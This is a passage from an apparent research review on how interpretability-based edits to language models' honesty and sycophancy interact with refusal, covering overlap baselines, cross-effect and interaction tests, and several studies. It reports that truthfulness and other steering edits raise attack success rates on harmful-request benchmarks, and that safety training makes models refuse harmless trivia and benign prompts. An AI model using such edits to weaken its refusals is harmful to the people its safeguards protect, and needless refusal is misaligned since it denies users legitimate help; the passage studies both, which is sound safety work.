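Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, applied this test to models that switch language when the input contains a planted Latin phrase. They compared the top 10 heads that respond to the phrase with the top 10 that carry the output language in ordinary text. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning three to six shared heads, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

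This calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to be picked, but important heads tend to cluster in certain layers. If both behaviors drew all their heads from the same 288 heads in the upper half of a 576-head model, the expected number of shared heads would double to 3.6, and six or more would be shared about one time in eight. With tighter clustering, six could be below average. For example, if a model has 16 heads per layer and each set takes four heads from each of the same eight layers, chance alone gives an average of one shared head per layer, or eight in total.

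A baseline should therefore pick heads at random within each layer, keeping the number that each set has there. Pandere and colleagues found most of their important heads in the upper half of each model, but calculated chance overlap across the whole model. This hardly affects their result, since the base and tuned models typically shared eight or nine of their top 10 heads, but it would matter for the modest overlaps that are more plausible between two different behaviors.

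Layer matching still doesn't account for heads or neurons that matter for almost any text, but a permutation test can. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the top neurons for many pairs of tasks to test whether tasks from the same domain overlap more than tasks from different domains. It estimates chance by shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times. Neurons that matter for everything raise the overlap of every pair, so they don't create a difference between same-domain and different-domain pairs. The test could work for honesty, refusal and sycophancy with several datasets per behavior, but with only one each there would be nothing to shuffle.

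The overlap expected by chance between two directions depends on the number of dimensions, d. The cosine of two random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is far outside that range, even though it means that only 1 percent of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Two random subspaces of k dimensions have an expected overlap of k/d, or 0.0005 for planes in the same stream. These baselines are easy to exceed because directions computed from a model's activations also reflect features common to many prompts. A stricter baseline would use a direction computed in the same way for an unrelated contrast, such as formal and informal text.

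### The ceiling set by repeated searches

Two searches for the same behavior do not always return the same components. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) lists the heads that one procedure selected in three runs that differed only in their random seed. The pairs of runs had Jaccard indices of 0.67, 0.56 and 0.86. With a procedure that varies this much, an overlap of 0.6 between two different behaviors would be about as high as the overlap between two runs on the same behavior. In three other settings, the same procedure selected identical heads every time, so the overlap between repeated runs has to be measured for each setup.

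Suppose refusal and sycophancy share six of their 32 heads, with 1.8 expected by chance. The ceiling is the number of heads shared by two searches for refusal. If that number is 24, the overlap between the two behaviors is (6 − 1.8)/(24 − 1.8) = 19 percent of the way from chance to the ceiling. If it is only eight, the same overlap is 68 percent of the way.

Sometimes the ceiling for overlap is barely above chance. When Sheng and Fu repeated their search on one model, the top groups of connections had a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80, while random circuits of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77. With so small a gap, we could learn little from comparing two behaviors.

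The measured overlap between subspaces also has a ceiling, because estimates of the same subspace vary with the prompts used. When Sharma and colleagues re-estimated their subspaces from resampled prompts, the estimates overlapped by an average of 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. An overlap of 0.33 between two behaviors would therefore be at the expected ceiling in Mistral, but only about half the ceiling in Llama. The study also found that subspaces for different categories of refusal overlapped by an average of 0.67 in Llama, so this measure could barely distinguish them.

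### Shared components without interference, and the reverse

In a hypothetical model, the residual stream has two coordinates, x and y. Later layers make the model refuse a request if x is high and keep a correct answer if y is high. One head writes (1, 0) when a request is harmful and (0, 1) when a user wrongly objects. Both behaviors use this same head, so their component sets overlap completely, but their directions are perpendicular. Erasing x stops refusal without affecting whether the model keeps correct answers, while deleting the head stops both behaviors.

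Now suppose that x controls both behaviors. One head writes (1, 0) when a request is harmful, and a different head in another layer writes (1, 0) when a user wrongly objects. The set overlap is zero, but the cosine between the heads' outputs is 1. Deleting the first head leaves the second working, but erasing x disables both behaviors.

| Arrangement | Heads in common | Cosine | Deleting the refusal head | Erasing the refusal direction |
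|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head, two directions | All | 0 | Breaks both behaviors | Breaks refusal only |
| Two heads, one direction | None | 1 | Breaks refusal only | Breaks both behaviors |

Set overlap neither implies interference nor rules it out. The right measure depends on the kind of edit. Comparing heads suits an edit that deletes or retrains them, and comparing directions suits a steering vector.

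Something like the first arrangement occurs in real models. In the 8-billion-parameter model that Lasnier and colleagues studied, one attention head in layer 27 was among the most important for both French and German, but its average outputs for the two languages had a cosine similarity close to zero.

Shared heads may also be dispensable. When Lasnier and colleagues removed the heads used for both the planted phrase and ordinary language processing, the models became worse at predicting German text. Predictions of French text hardly changed in the two larger models, possibly because heavy training on French had given them other ways to process it.

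Even comparing both heads and directions can miss a decision that components share later in the model, as with the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found. Sharma and colleagues also report that subspace overlap did not reliably predict how strongly editing one behavior affected another.

### The cross-effect matrix

A direct test edits one behavior and measures the others. The cross-effect of edit A on behavior B is

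effect(A → B) = score of B with edit A − score of B with no edit

A cross-effect matrix has a row for each edit and a column for each behavior. With one edit for each of honesty, refusal and sycophancy, it has nine entries. The three on the diagonal are the intended effects, and the other six are cross-effects. To fill it in, researchers test the unedited model and each of the three edited models on all three behaviors.

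The matrix need not be symmetric. Sharma and colleagues built one for eight categories of harmful request, so it compares parts of refusal rather than separate behaviors. They scored refusal as the log-probability of the label "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for sexual content lowered the score on hate and harassment requests by 3.87, which lowered the odds of refusal over compliance by a factor of about 48. Removing the subspace for hate and harassment raised the score on sexual requests by 0.54. Testing only the second edit would have suggested that the two categories hardly interact.

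The values across a row show how specific an edit is. Removing the sexual-content subspace lowered the score by 3.74 to 4.23 in all eight categories, so the edit weakened refusal in general. Columns are harder to compare if they use different units, such as log-probability for refusal and accuracy for truthfulness.

Each entry is also an average, which can hide changes in individual answers. A large change in a log-probability score may leave every answer the same if the model was far from the point where it would switch. Conversely, if an edit makes the model start refusing 10 percent of all prompts and start answering a different 10 percent, the refusal rate doesn't change. Counting the changes in each direction would reveal this.

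### Testing two edits together

Even a full cross-effect matrix doesn't show what happens when two edits are in the model at once. That takes a four-condition test: no edit, edit A only, edit B only, and both. With S for the score in each condition, the interaction is

interaction = S(both) − S(A) − S(B) + S(none)

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a developer checks whether two other edits weaken refusal:

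| Condition | Harmful requests refused (invented) |
|---|---|
| No edit | 95% |
| Truthfulness edit only | 90% |
| Sycophancy edit only | 92% |
| Both edits | 70% |

The truthfulness edit alone lowers the refusal rate by 5 points, and the sycophancy edit alone lowers it by 3. If these effects were additive, the model with both edits would have a refusal rate of 95 − 5 − 3 = 87 percent. Its actual rate is 70 percent, so the interaction is −17 points. Comparing only the first and last rows would show the 25-point drop, but not that 17 of those points come from combining the edits.

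An interaction is harder to measure than a single score because it combines the sampling error of all four conditions. With 200 separate prompts per condition, the −17-point interaction would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 50 prompts per condition, the standard error would be about 9.2 points, and the result could easily be noise. Using the same prompts in every condition usually reduces the error.

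Adding percentages can also mislead near 0 and 100. If two edits each cut refusal from 95 to 40 percent, adding their effects predicts a rate of −15 percent. Any observed rate will be higher than that, so the interaction will always be positive. One remedy is to add effects on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p. In the invented example, this predicts a refusal rate of 84.5 percent instead of 87. The observed 70 percent is well below both, so the interaction is present on either scale.

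A full test of three edits has eight conditions, since each edit can be present or absent. Testing them only in pairs would miss a problem that appears only when all three are installed. For edits that involve training, researchers also need to specify how they combined them, because training two edits separately and merging them can give a different model from training the second edit on top of the first.

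### Controls

Editing almost any part of a model may change its behavior, so a claim of interference needs a comparison with random components of the same number and type, from the same layers. Pandere and colleagues deleted the five attention heads that contributed most to a model following the prompt over its own knowledge. In base models, this lowered the rate of following the prompt by 31 to 83 percentage points. Deleting ten random sets of five heads from the upper half of the same models changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. In all six models, base and tuned, the chosen heads had a larger effect than any of the ten random sets. For a single model, that would happen by chance about one time in 11, so more random sets would have made the test stronger.

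A random edit used as a control should also change the activations as much as the real edit does. Sharma and colleagues found that removing a learned subspace had 147 to 319 times the effect of removing a random one. But a random plane in thousands of dimensions contains almost none of a typical activation, so removing it barely changes anything. Two real edits should also be matched in strength before they are compared, for example by tuning both until they change their own target behaviors equally. Testing several strengths helps too. When Sharma and colleagues weakened one edit in steps, its largest side effect shrank along with its intended effect but remained comparable to it in size.

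Checking output quality guards against broken models that happen to score well. One of the reward schemes that Mytsyk and colleagues tested made SmolLM3-3B give the same answer to every true/false question. Such a model never changes its answer when a user objects, so under one prompt its measured sycophancy fell to zero, while its accuracy under pressure dropped by 25 points. Similarly, a model that produces gibberish complies with no harmful requests, and one that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score. Tests should therefore measure accuracy on ordinary questions, refusals of harmless requests and the share of answers that are readable, preferably under more than one prompt format.

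Researchers should also edit in both directions, strengthening the components in one run and weakening them in another. If strengthening a sycophancy component lowers refusal and weakening it raises refusal, the component probably influences both behaviors. If both edits lower refusal, general damage to the model is a better explanation. Pandere and colleagues predicted the direction of change for six such edits in each of six models, and all 36 predictions were right. The models were closely related, so the 36 results are not independent, but general damage is unlikely to produce that pattern.

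## Honesty and refusal

Editing a model to make it more honest could make it refuse more or less often. If it is trained to correct false claims, it may become readier to answer in general, including when it should decline. Training it to admit ignorance means teaching it to decline more often, which may also lead it to decline more harmful requests. Researchers have found evidence for both effects, sometimes in the same model.

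### Truthfulness edits that weaken refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) applied two existing truthfulness methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Inference-time intervention shifts the outputs of the attention heads that best separate true answers from false ones, and TruthX moves activations along a "truthful" direction learned by an autoencoder. Both methods improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, but they also raised its attack success rate on AdvBench and StrongReject, two collections of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled the model's reply unsafe.

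The researchers also tried inference-time intervention on three older Llama-2 Chat models. On AdvBench, the edited models had an ASR of 26.0 percent at 7 billion parameters, 8.9 percent at 13 billion and 20.6 percent at 70 billion. On StrongReject, the figures were 13.7, 23.6 and 8.3 percent, so size made no consistent difference. The researchers report no figures for the unedited models, but Arditi and colleagues measured an ASR of 0 to 0.5 percent for them on another set of harmful requests, so the edit probably caused most of the successful attacks.

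Some of those successes were mild. In one published example, the prompt requested a tutorial on making a fire spread "quickly and safely", and the edited model explained how to light a fire in a fire pit. Such a reply adds as much to the ASR as one containing working malware.

To vary the strength of the edit, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter of rank 1 on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. An adapter of this kind changes an MLP output matrix W to

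W′ = W + b aᵀ

For any input x, it adds (a·x)b, which is always a multiple of the vector b. Training on wrong answers should make b a direction for hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. Steering along b should make the model less truthful, and steering against it more truthful. The table shows the results in percent. Negative strengths mean steering against hallucination.

| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | ASR on AdvBench | ASR on StrongReject |
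|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

No strength in the table makes the model clearly more truthful while leaving refusal nearly intact. At −2, refusal weakens only slightly, but accuracy is only 1.2 points above the unedited model's. That gain may be noise, because each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about 1.2 points even if the test used all 817 TruthfulQA questions. Accuracy first rises clearly at −3, by 5.8 points, but ASR on AdvBench rises by 27 points.

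The steep rise could come from a steady push against refusal. If the unedited model favors refusing by a wide margin, a weak edit narrows the margin without changing many replies, and a slightly stronger one flips many of them at once. In that case, the edit at −2 has already reduced the model's safety margin, and a second edit or a manipulative prompt could remove the rest. Mahmoud and colleagues measured direct refusal, so their curve doesn't show how the model would respond under such pressure.

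### What the curve measures

Mahmoud and colleagues define truthfulness as giving correct answers while minimizing "unnecessary suppression of information". An edit can therefore make a model more truthful under this definition by making it more willing to answer, which is close to the opposite of refusing.

In the paper's own example, the ordinary model declines to say whether one racial group commits more crimes than another, while the "truth-seeking" model lists crime rates for six groups. All six rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests that the model made them up. If so, it has become more willing to answer but not more truthful.

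The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. The unedited model scores 14.4 percent in the table above but 34.8 percent on the single-answer multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA elsewhere in the same paper. The researchers don't explain how they scored answers for the lower figure, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from correcting wrong answers and how much from answering questions the model used to decline.

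The experiment also has no control vector, which matters because steering toward traits unrelated to truth can weaken refusal too. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering six models toward various other traits changed the attack success rate (ASR) by between −50 and +57 percentage points. Steering one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward "self-awareness" raised its ASR from 4 to 42 percent, and adding simple attacks raised it to 80 percent. The size of the change correlated with the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction.

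Mahmoud and colleagues don't report the cosine between their hallucination direction and the refusal direction, although they used a refusal direction elsewhere in the study. If steering against hallucination also steers against refusal, that overlap alone could explain much of the curve.

Another possible explanation is that the edit changes how replies begin. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examined vectors learned from harmless data, such as examples of following instructions or writing in a fixed format. These vectors weakened refusal in Llama and Gemma models partly by making the usual opening words of a refusal less likely. Some replies from the adapter experiment open with garbled phrases such as "I'm'd be happy to help you with that", which fits this explanation. Testing a vector trained to change formatting, at a matched strength, would show how much of the rise in ASR is related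 to truthfulness.

Steering in the other direction gave inconclusive results. At +1, the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 0.8 to 0.2 percent, a difference of about three prompts in 500, but so few attacks had succeeded before steering that there was almost no room for improvement. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the whole curve, though, because accuracy kept rising as refusal fell sharply.

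### Hallucination heads and refusal heads

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that serve both behaviors. To find them, they removed or weakened one head at a time and measured the effect on the log-probability of an answer y:

I(y) = log P(y, head intact) − log P(y, head removed)

A head's contrastive score is its effect on a wrong answer minus its effect on the right one:

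C = I(wrong) − I(right)

If removing a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, its score is the difference, 0.4. The positive score means the head raises the log-probability of the wrong answer more than that of the right one. Mahmoud and colleagues call such a head a hallucination head. They computed the scores on 800 samples from TruthfulQA, in which the model had to choose between a true and a false answer labeled A and B.

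In the unedited model, hallucination heads were most active in the middle and later layers. Using the adapter to steer the model toward truthfulness reduced their influence and strengthened heads that favored correct answers.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with harmful requests, using a refusal and a harmful reply as the two options. Heads that favored the refusal counted as refusal heads, and the adapter weakened these too. They report a "notable overlap" between hallucination heads and refusal heads in the unedited model. When they patched out the top 20 shared heads and boosted heads that did not promote refusal, the attack success rate rose on both benchmarks.

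This result shows that the patched heads, probably helped by the boosted ones, affect refusal, but not that one computation produces both refusal and hallucination. The researchers had picked the heads partly for their effect on refusal, so removing them should weaken refusal whether or not they also contribute to hallucination. A single head can also write along separate directions for the two behaviors. The fine-tuning method that Mahmoud and colleagues propose relies on this possibility, using SAE features to separate refusal from hallucination within the shared heads.

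Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the length of the two lists, the number of heads they share or the overlap expected by chance. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random lists of 143 heads each would share 20 on average. The experiment also lacks a control that removes 20 random heads. The appendix includes a random control, but it is for the SAE features in the fine-tuning method.

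The choice of prompts could have inflated the overlap. To find refusal heads, the researchers used 157 StrongReject prompts on which the adapter had already broken the model's refusal. The adapter is more likely to affect heads that matter on those prompts than other heads. In both searches, the model also had to answer with the letter A or B, so a head that helps turn a choice into a letter could score highly in both without having much to do with truth or harm.

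A more convincing experiment would keep the adapter switched on and restore only the shared heads to their original activity. If refusal returned, the shared heads would probably be responsible for both effects if the gain in truthfulness disappeared, but the effects would be separable if the model stayed truthful. Comparing the shared heads with an equal number of heads found only in the refusal search would also help.

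### Neurons whose suppression reduces both errors and compliance

Reducing hallucination doesn't always weaken refusal. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict wrong answers in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong, excluding those where it admitted ignorance. They then trained a sparse classifier to distinguish the two groups using each neuron's contribution to the answer.

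The classifier needed fewer than 0.04 percent of the neurons. It detected wrong TriviaQA answers with 70 to 84 percent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 percent for the same number of random neurons. It also worked on made-up entities in most of the models, but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where it did worse than random neurons.

To test whether these neurons affect behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Amplifying the neurons generally made the models answer harmful requests more often, and suppressing them had the opposite effect, though in some models the trend was not steady. The requests were placed inside jailbreak templates, so the experiment tested pressure refusal. The researchers used random neurons as a control for the classifier but not for the scaling, so the evidence that these neurons in particular control refusal is weaker than the evidence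 that they predict errors.

This effect is the opposite of the one Mahmoud and colleagues found, possibly because the errors are of different kinds. When a model doesn't know an obscure fact, the honest reply is to say so. Neurons that are active when it makes up an answer instead may promote answering no matter what, which Gao and colleagues call over-compliance. If so, suppressing them would make the model decline more requests of all kinds. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, a model can correct a popular misconception by giving a different answer rather than declining.

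### Admitting ignorance as a form of refusal

*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into those where a model can't do what the user asks and those where it shouldn't. Admitting ignorance belongs to the "cannot" group, so it is a kind of refusal as well as a part of honesty.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one set, a model should refuse to give the phone number of a character in a novel, which doesn't exist, or of a woman in the user's apartment building, which is private. It should answer the two matching controls, which ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

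The study used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each that the researchers trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept a set of prompts only if all six models refused and answered as intended, so the results cover clear cases rather than borderline ones.

Son and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of refusal, knowledge and safety, by subtracting the mean activation on the controls from the mean activation on the prompts that call for refusal. In each model, they then took the layer where the two directions were most alike, which was a quarter to halfway through the network. The cosine similarity there was between 0.70 and 0.79, compared with about 0.016 for random directions.

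The researchers also defined a common direction halfway between the two. Each refusal direction had a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along it, and 0.32 to 0.39 perpendicular to it. These numbers sound like further evidence of sharing, but they follow from the cosine c alone:

component along the common direction = √((1 + c)/2)

Two perpendicular directions would still score 0.71, so the cosine is the figure to use. Its value is consistent with a substantial difference between the two kinds of refusal.

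Matching the prompts rules out some trivial explanations for the cosine, but not all. In the phone-number example, both refused prompts ask about an individual and both controls ask about an institution. If many of the sets follow this pattern, part of the common direction could represent that difference instead of refusal.

Other evidence links the common direction to refusal more directly. In the final layer of the trained Llama model, it promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure". Adding either the knowledge or the safety direction made the trained models refuse more of the harmless controls. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma.

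The cosine can vary greatly with the choice of prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, Joad and colleagues compared the direction for questions with no determinate answer with two safety directions. The cosine was 0.72 when the harmful prompts came from the same dataset as the unanswerable questions, and 0.31 when they came from a different one. For requests beyond the model's abilities, the figures were 0.69 and 0.30. Son and colleagues used closely matched prompts, so their result of about 0.7 for Gemma may be near the top of the range.

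### The heads behind the common direction

Son and colleagues scored attention heads by how much each writes along the common direction. Removing the top five heads in each of the three further-trained models reduced the activations' component along the direction more than removing random heads did. Copying the five heads' activity from refused prompts into the runs on harmless controls increased the component more than copying random heads' activity did.

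The comparison with random heads is an advantage over the work on hallucination heads, but the test measures position along a direction, not whether the model refuses. Son and colleagues chose the heads because they write along that direction, so removing them was very likely to reduce the measured value. Son and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't establish a complete causal circuit.

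The models also differ in where these heads are. In Llama and Qwen, they are in the last fifth of the network, after the layers where the two refusal directions are most alike, so the heads can't have produced that similarity, though they may reinforce it. In Gemma, the top heads are spread from about 12 to 60 percent of the way through the network. A developer who found the heads in Llama could not assume that an edit at the same depth would work in Gemma.

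Knowledge refusals and safety refusals become distinct mainly in a model's late layers. Son and colleagues took the part of the final knowledge direction that is not shared with safety and traced it back through the layers. Activations for the two kinds of refusal barely differed along it until the last few layers. In the trained Llama model, the difference favored words such as "presently" for knowledge refusals and "legal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that refusal is determined first and the reason for it later. If that is right, an edit to early layers would tend to change both kinds of refusal, while an edit to late layers might change only the explanation.

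### Unequal transfer between the two kinds

A cosine is the same in both directions, but one kind of refusal can still be a better guide to the other. Son and colleagues trained a probe to separate each kind of refusal from its controls, then tested it on the other kind. These are the accuracies for the original models, in percent:

| Model | Safety probe on safety | Safety probe on knowledge | Knowledge probe on knowledge | Knowledge probe on safety |
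|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 81.8 | 84.7 | 94.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6 | 80.5 | 96.2 | 58.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.6 | 85.9 | 96.2 | 58.6 |

The safety probe works about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, while the knowledge probe barely works on safety refusals (guessing would score 50 percent). The gap was similar in the further-trained models, in two newer models (Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) and in a separate set of 125 matched examples.

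A likely reason is that the knowledge probe can rely on a cue that safety prompts don't contain, such as a fictional name, which would make it accurate on its own data but nearly useless elsewhere. The probe's cut-off may also be wrong for safety prompts, even if the probe ranks them fairly well. Son and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on the cut-off, so some of the gap may come from this problem. Gao and colleagues avoided it by using a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off when they moved their classifier between models.

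Joad and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in behavior when they erased one direction at a time and counted how many refusals disappeared. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, erasing the direction for indeterminate questions stopped 50 percent of refusals of unanswerable or otherwise ill-posed requests, but only 7 percent of refusals on content grounds. Erasing a safety direction from the same dataset stopped 51 and 22 percent, respectively. In Qwen-7B, erasing the indeterminate direction stopped 7 percent of refusals of ill-posed requests and under 1 percent of refusals on content grounds, compared with 34 and 72 percent for the safety direction. The pattern did not hold in Gemma-2-9B, where erasing either direction had almost no effect.

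This suggests that editing a model's safety refusal is more likely to disturb its admissions of ignorance than the reverse.

### Retraining one kind of refusal

While preparing their models, Son and colleagues also trained versions on only one kind of refusal, which directly measures cross-effects. This training changed all the weights, so the edits are not localized. The table shows the percentages for replies to TriviaQA questions and refusals of AdvBench requests.

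| Model | Training | Trivia correct | Trivia wrong | Trivia declined | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 63.1 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 21.4 |
| | Knowledge | 51.6 | 8.7 | 39.7 | 31.4 |
| | Safety | 48.5 | 19.2 | 32.3 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.3 | 30.3 | 24.5 | 12.3 |
| | Knowledge | 43.8 | 11.0 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| | Safety | 39.5 | 20.6 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 68.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 57.1 |
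| | Knowledge | 53.3 | 9.2 | 37.5 | 70.0 |
| | Safety | 45.5 | 12.6 | 41.9 | 70.2 |

Training a model to admit ignorance raised its refusal of harmful requests by 10 to 13 points in all three model families. Training it to refuse harmful requests raised its refusal of trivia questions by 15 to 30 points. This safety training made Llama more reluctant to answer but no better at recognizing what it didn't know. Nearly all of its extra refusals replaced correct answers, whose share fell by 14.6 points, while the share of wrong answers fell by only 0.6.

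Knowledge training was more selective, but it also affected responses to harmless requests. On prompts that only sound dangerous, refusals rose from 26 to 60 percent in Llama and from 35 to 55 percent in Qwen, but fell from 83 to 69 percent in Gemma. Higher refusal of harmful requests may therefore reflect a general reluctance to answer, at least in Llama and Qwen.

The changes in the last column are more informative than the levels. Son and colleagues report that the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 21 percent of AdvBench requests, while Mahmoud and colleagues found unsafe replies to fewer than 1 percent. The two measures are not interchangeable because a reply can be safe without being a refusal, which may explain part of the gap.

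### Correcting facts and declining to answer

These findings are compatible if an edit's effect on refusal depends on what the model does instead of stating a falsehood. After knowledge training, a model admits ignorance in many cases where it used to answer wrongly, and it also refuses more harmful requests. Suppressing the neurons that Gao and colleagues found may work similarly. The adapter and the two truthfulness methods that Mahmoud and colleagues tested are meant to produce better answers, and refusal falls.

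The way researchers tune an edit may reinforce this difference. Li and colleagues tuned inference-time intervention for informativeness as well as truthfulness. The informativeness criterion penalizes declining to answer, so this tuning may favor settings that weaken refusal.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be a good model for testing this explanation because both main studies use it. Researchers could run the adapter at each strength on Son and colleagues' matched prompts and count how often the model still admits ignorance. If those admissions disappear at about the same strength as safety refusals, the adapter is probably pushing against the common direction. If the model still admits ignorance while answering harmful requests, the adapter must be weakening safety refusal in some other way.

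## Sycophancy and refusal

A model may help with a dangerous request because it fails to recognize the danger or because it tends to go along with users. If sycophancy explains many of these failures, reducing it should also make the model refuse more dangerous requests.

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can comply with requests for false claims even when they have the knowledge to reject them. The researchers asked five models to write false medical claims about two names for the same drug, such as that acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt allowed refusal and included a cue to recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 of the 50 and gave the right reason. Plain instruction-following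 would explain the initial compliance as well as sycophancy would.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations in which a user grows more delusional over 12 turns and finally wants help acting on the delusion. Across eight models, confirming the delusion and enabling the harm were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.77). Some of this correlation could have other causes, because both scores got worse when the user disguised the harmful intent, and the same judge model assigned both. To find out whether sycophancy causes harmful compliance, researchers need to change a model's sycophancy and then measure refusal.

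### Choosing a sycophancy feature

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, ran that experiment on three Qwen3.5 base models (2B, 9B and 35B-A3B). They first looked for a sparse-autoencoder (SAE) feature linked to sycophancy. For each model, they generated prompts in seven areas where pleasing the user conflicts with good judgment, including bad plans, false premises, biased judgments and harmful requests. The model answered every prompt twice, once when told to be sycophantic and once when told to be independent. This gave 1,400 pairs of answers, 200 from each area.

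Each feature got a score s for each answer, which was the average of its five highest activations in the first 128 tokens. The researchers then computed

contrast = average over pairs of [s(sycophantic answer) − s(independent answer)]

and picked the feature with the largest contrast out of 32,768 in the 2B and 35B-A3B models and 65,536 in the 9B model. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes differences in topic. It doesn't remove everything else that changes when a model follows an instruction to flatter, such as tone.

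A large contrast shows only that a feature is associated with sycophancy, so Wang and colleagues also steered with the feature. In the 2B model, adding its direction made 87.7 percent of initially independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it made 57.4 percent of initially sycophantic answers independent. The feature therefore has a causal effect, though steering induced sycophancy more often than it removed it.

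### Why adding the feature in training leaves less sycophancy

Wang and colleagues wanted a change that would last after they stopped steering. Their method, compensatory feature injection, adds the sycophancy direction while the model trains on sycophantic answers and removes it afterward. At each position where the model predicts a token of the answer, the activation x in one layer becomes

x′ = x + βv

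where v is the feature's direction at length one and β is the strength. The training data contained 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary instruction examples, and all the model's weights could change. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on the same data without the injection, which they call ordinary fine-tuning.

Injecting a sycophancy vector during training reduces the sycophancy the model learns, because training changes the weights only as far as it needs to. Suppose the injection raises the probability of the next sycophantic token from 50 to 90 percent. The gradient that pushes the model's score for that token upward has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The weights then learn less of the behavior, since the injected vector already produces most of it.

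Wang and colleagues also give a simplified model of the result. Let a be how far the weights themselves push along the sycophancy direction, a₀ its value before training and t the value that the training answers call for. Training minimizes

(w/2)(a + β − t)² + (ρ/2)(a − a₀)²

where w is the weight on fitting the answers and ρ is the resistance to change. The minimum is at

a = [w(t − β) + ρa₀] / (w + ρ)

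With a₀ = 0, t = 10 and w = ρ, ordinary fine-tuning ends at a = 5. With an injection of β = 4, it ends at a = 3. The total push is 7 during training and drops to 3 when the researchers remove the injection. An injection of β = −4 works against the training answers, so the weights move further to offset it and end at a = 7.

The trained models followed this pattern at low strengths. Wang and colleagues compared positive and negative injections at strengths of 1, 2 and 5, and measured sycophancy on 400 new prompts with the injection removed. On average, the negative version was more sycophantic by 36.8 percentage points in the 2B model, 6.5 in the 9B and 41.0 in the 35B-A3B. Three random SAE features gave differences of −5.8 to 1.2 points in the 2B model, −1.1 to 0.8 in the 9B and −14.5 to 15.0 in the 35B-A3B, so an arbitrary direction can have a sizable effect in the 35B-A3B. At higher strengths,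 random directions sometimes reduced sycophancy as much as the chosen one.

All these reductions are relative to a model the researchers had trained to be sycophantic. Injection limited what the model learned from bad data, but didn't necessarily make it less sycophantic than the original base model. The results therefore don't directly address how to make an existing assistant less sycophantic.

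### Direct refusal hardly follows

Wang and colleagues tested direct refusal with 296 clearly harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. They counted an answer as compliance if it contained usable help, even if it also included a warning. With an injection strength of 5, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points in the 2B model and 53.5 points in the 35B-A3B model, relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Direct refusal fell by 7.1 points in the 2B model and rose by 1.7 points in the 35B-A3B model. In the 9B model, a stronger injection also reduced sycophancy substantially, and refusal fell slightly.

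The changes in refusal amount to 21 fewer refusals in the 2B model and five more in the 35B-A3B. If the two versions of a model had faced separate sets of requests, the difference between them would have a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so neither change is clearly more than noise. Random directions could also match or exceed the refusal gains from the sycophancy feature, so even a clear gain would not have shown that lower sycophancy caused it.

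Negative injection supported the same conclusion. It made all three models considerably more sycophantic, but refusal stayed the same in the 9B model, rose slightly in the 35B-A3B and fell modestly in the 2B.

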